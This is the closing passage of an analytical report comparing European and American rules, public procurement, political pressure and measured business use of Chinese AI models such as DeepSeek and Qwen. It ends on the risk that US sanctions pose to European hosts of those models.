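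| Public procurement | No EU-wide ban; Czech state bodies may use DeepSeek only in isolated local copies; France's state platform offered DeepSeek and Qwen | DeepSeek's models barred from defence work, and its technology from civilian agencies' systems |
| Political pressure on firms | Little; authorities have pursued DeepSeek and written to app stores | House inquiry into three companies; threats of sanctions on developers |
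| Disclosure to customers | No general duty to name the base model | No general duty; officials discussed compulsory website notices |
| Vendor products | No Chinese model announced in Copilot; Proton's and Infomaniak's assistants run partly on Qwen | No Chinese model announced in Copilot; Cursor, Harvey and Thomson Reuters sell products built on Chinese models |
| Measured use | 2% of German companies that use AI named DeepSeek and 1% named Qwen | 6.1% of AI-buying firms in Ramp's data paid a platform for open-weight models of any origin; more than 30% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter went to Chinese models |

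The usage figures measure different things, so they cannot show whether European or American firms use Chinese models more. Up to 11 percent of German companies that use AI named an open-weight family, including Llama, so they may not lag behind American firms in using open models generally. American software companies probably lead in heavy use, because no reported European case matches DoorDash's 25 Chinese model families.

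Private companies in Europe and the United States have about the same legal freedom to run a Chinese model on a local server. Europe's privacy law places stricter limits on using the developer's own service, which American companies can use with few federal obstacles. American law is stricter than European law for the public sector and its suppliers, especially on DeepSeek.

Europe's public sector is more open to Chinese models than that of the United States, and its private firms face less political pressure over them. In September 2026 the US Federal Register withdrew a search tool built on Qwen on the day that internet users pointed out its origin, as Mendès France notes. France's DINUM published a warning but kept its Chinese models available. Mendès France goes too far in calling Europe apathetic, given the Treasury's decision in June and the tests that EU bodies have begun. But no European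 firm has had to explain its choice of model to a parliamentary committee, as Airbnb and DoorDash did, and a European company that adopts Qwen has less reason to fear a sudden ban at home.

American measures can still reach European users. The ban on DeepSeek's models in Pentagon contracts would also apply to a European company that supplies an American base in Germany. Sanctions would reach further. If the US Treasury forbade dealings with Moonshot, Microsoft would probably stop selling Kimi K3 in both its European and American data centres, and a European host with customers or bank accounts in the United States might do the same. A firm that rents a Chinese model in Europe as a hedge against American restrictions should therefore check how much its host depends on the American market, or keep its own copy of the weights.
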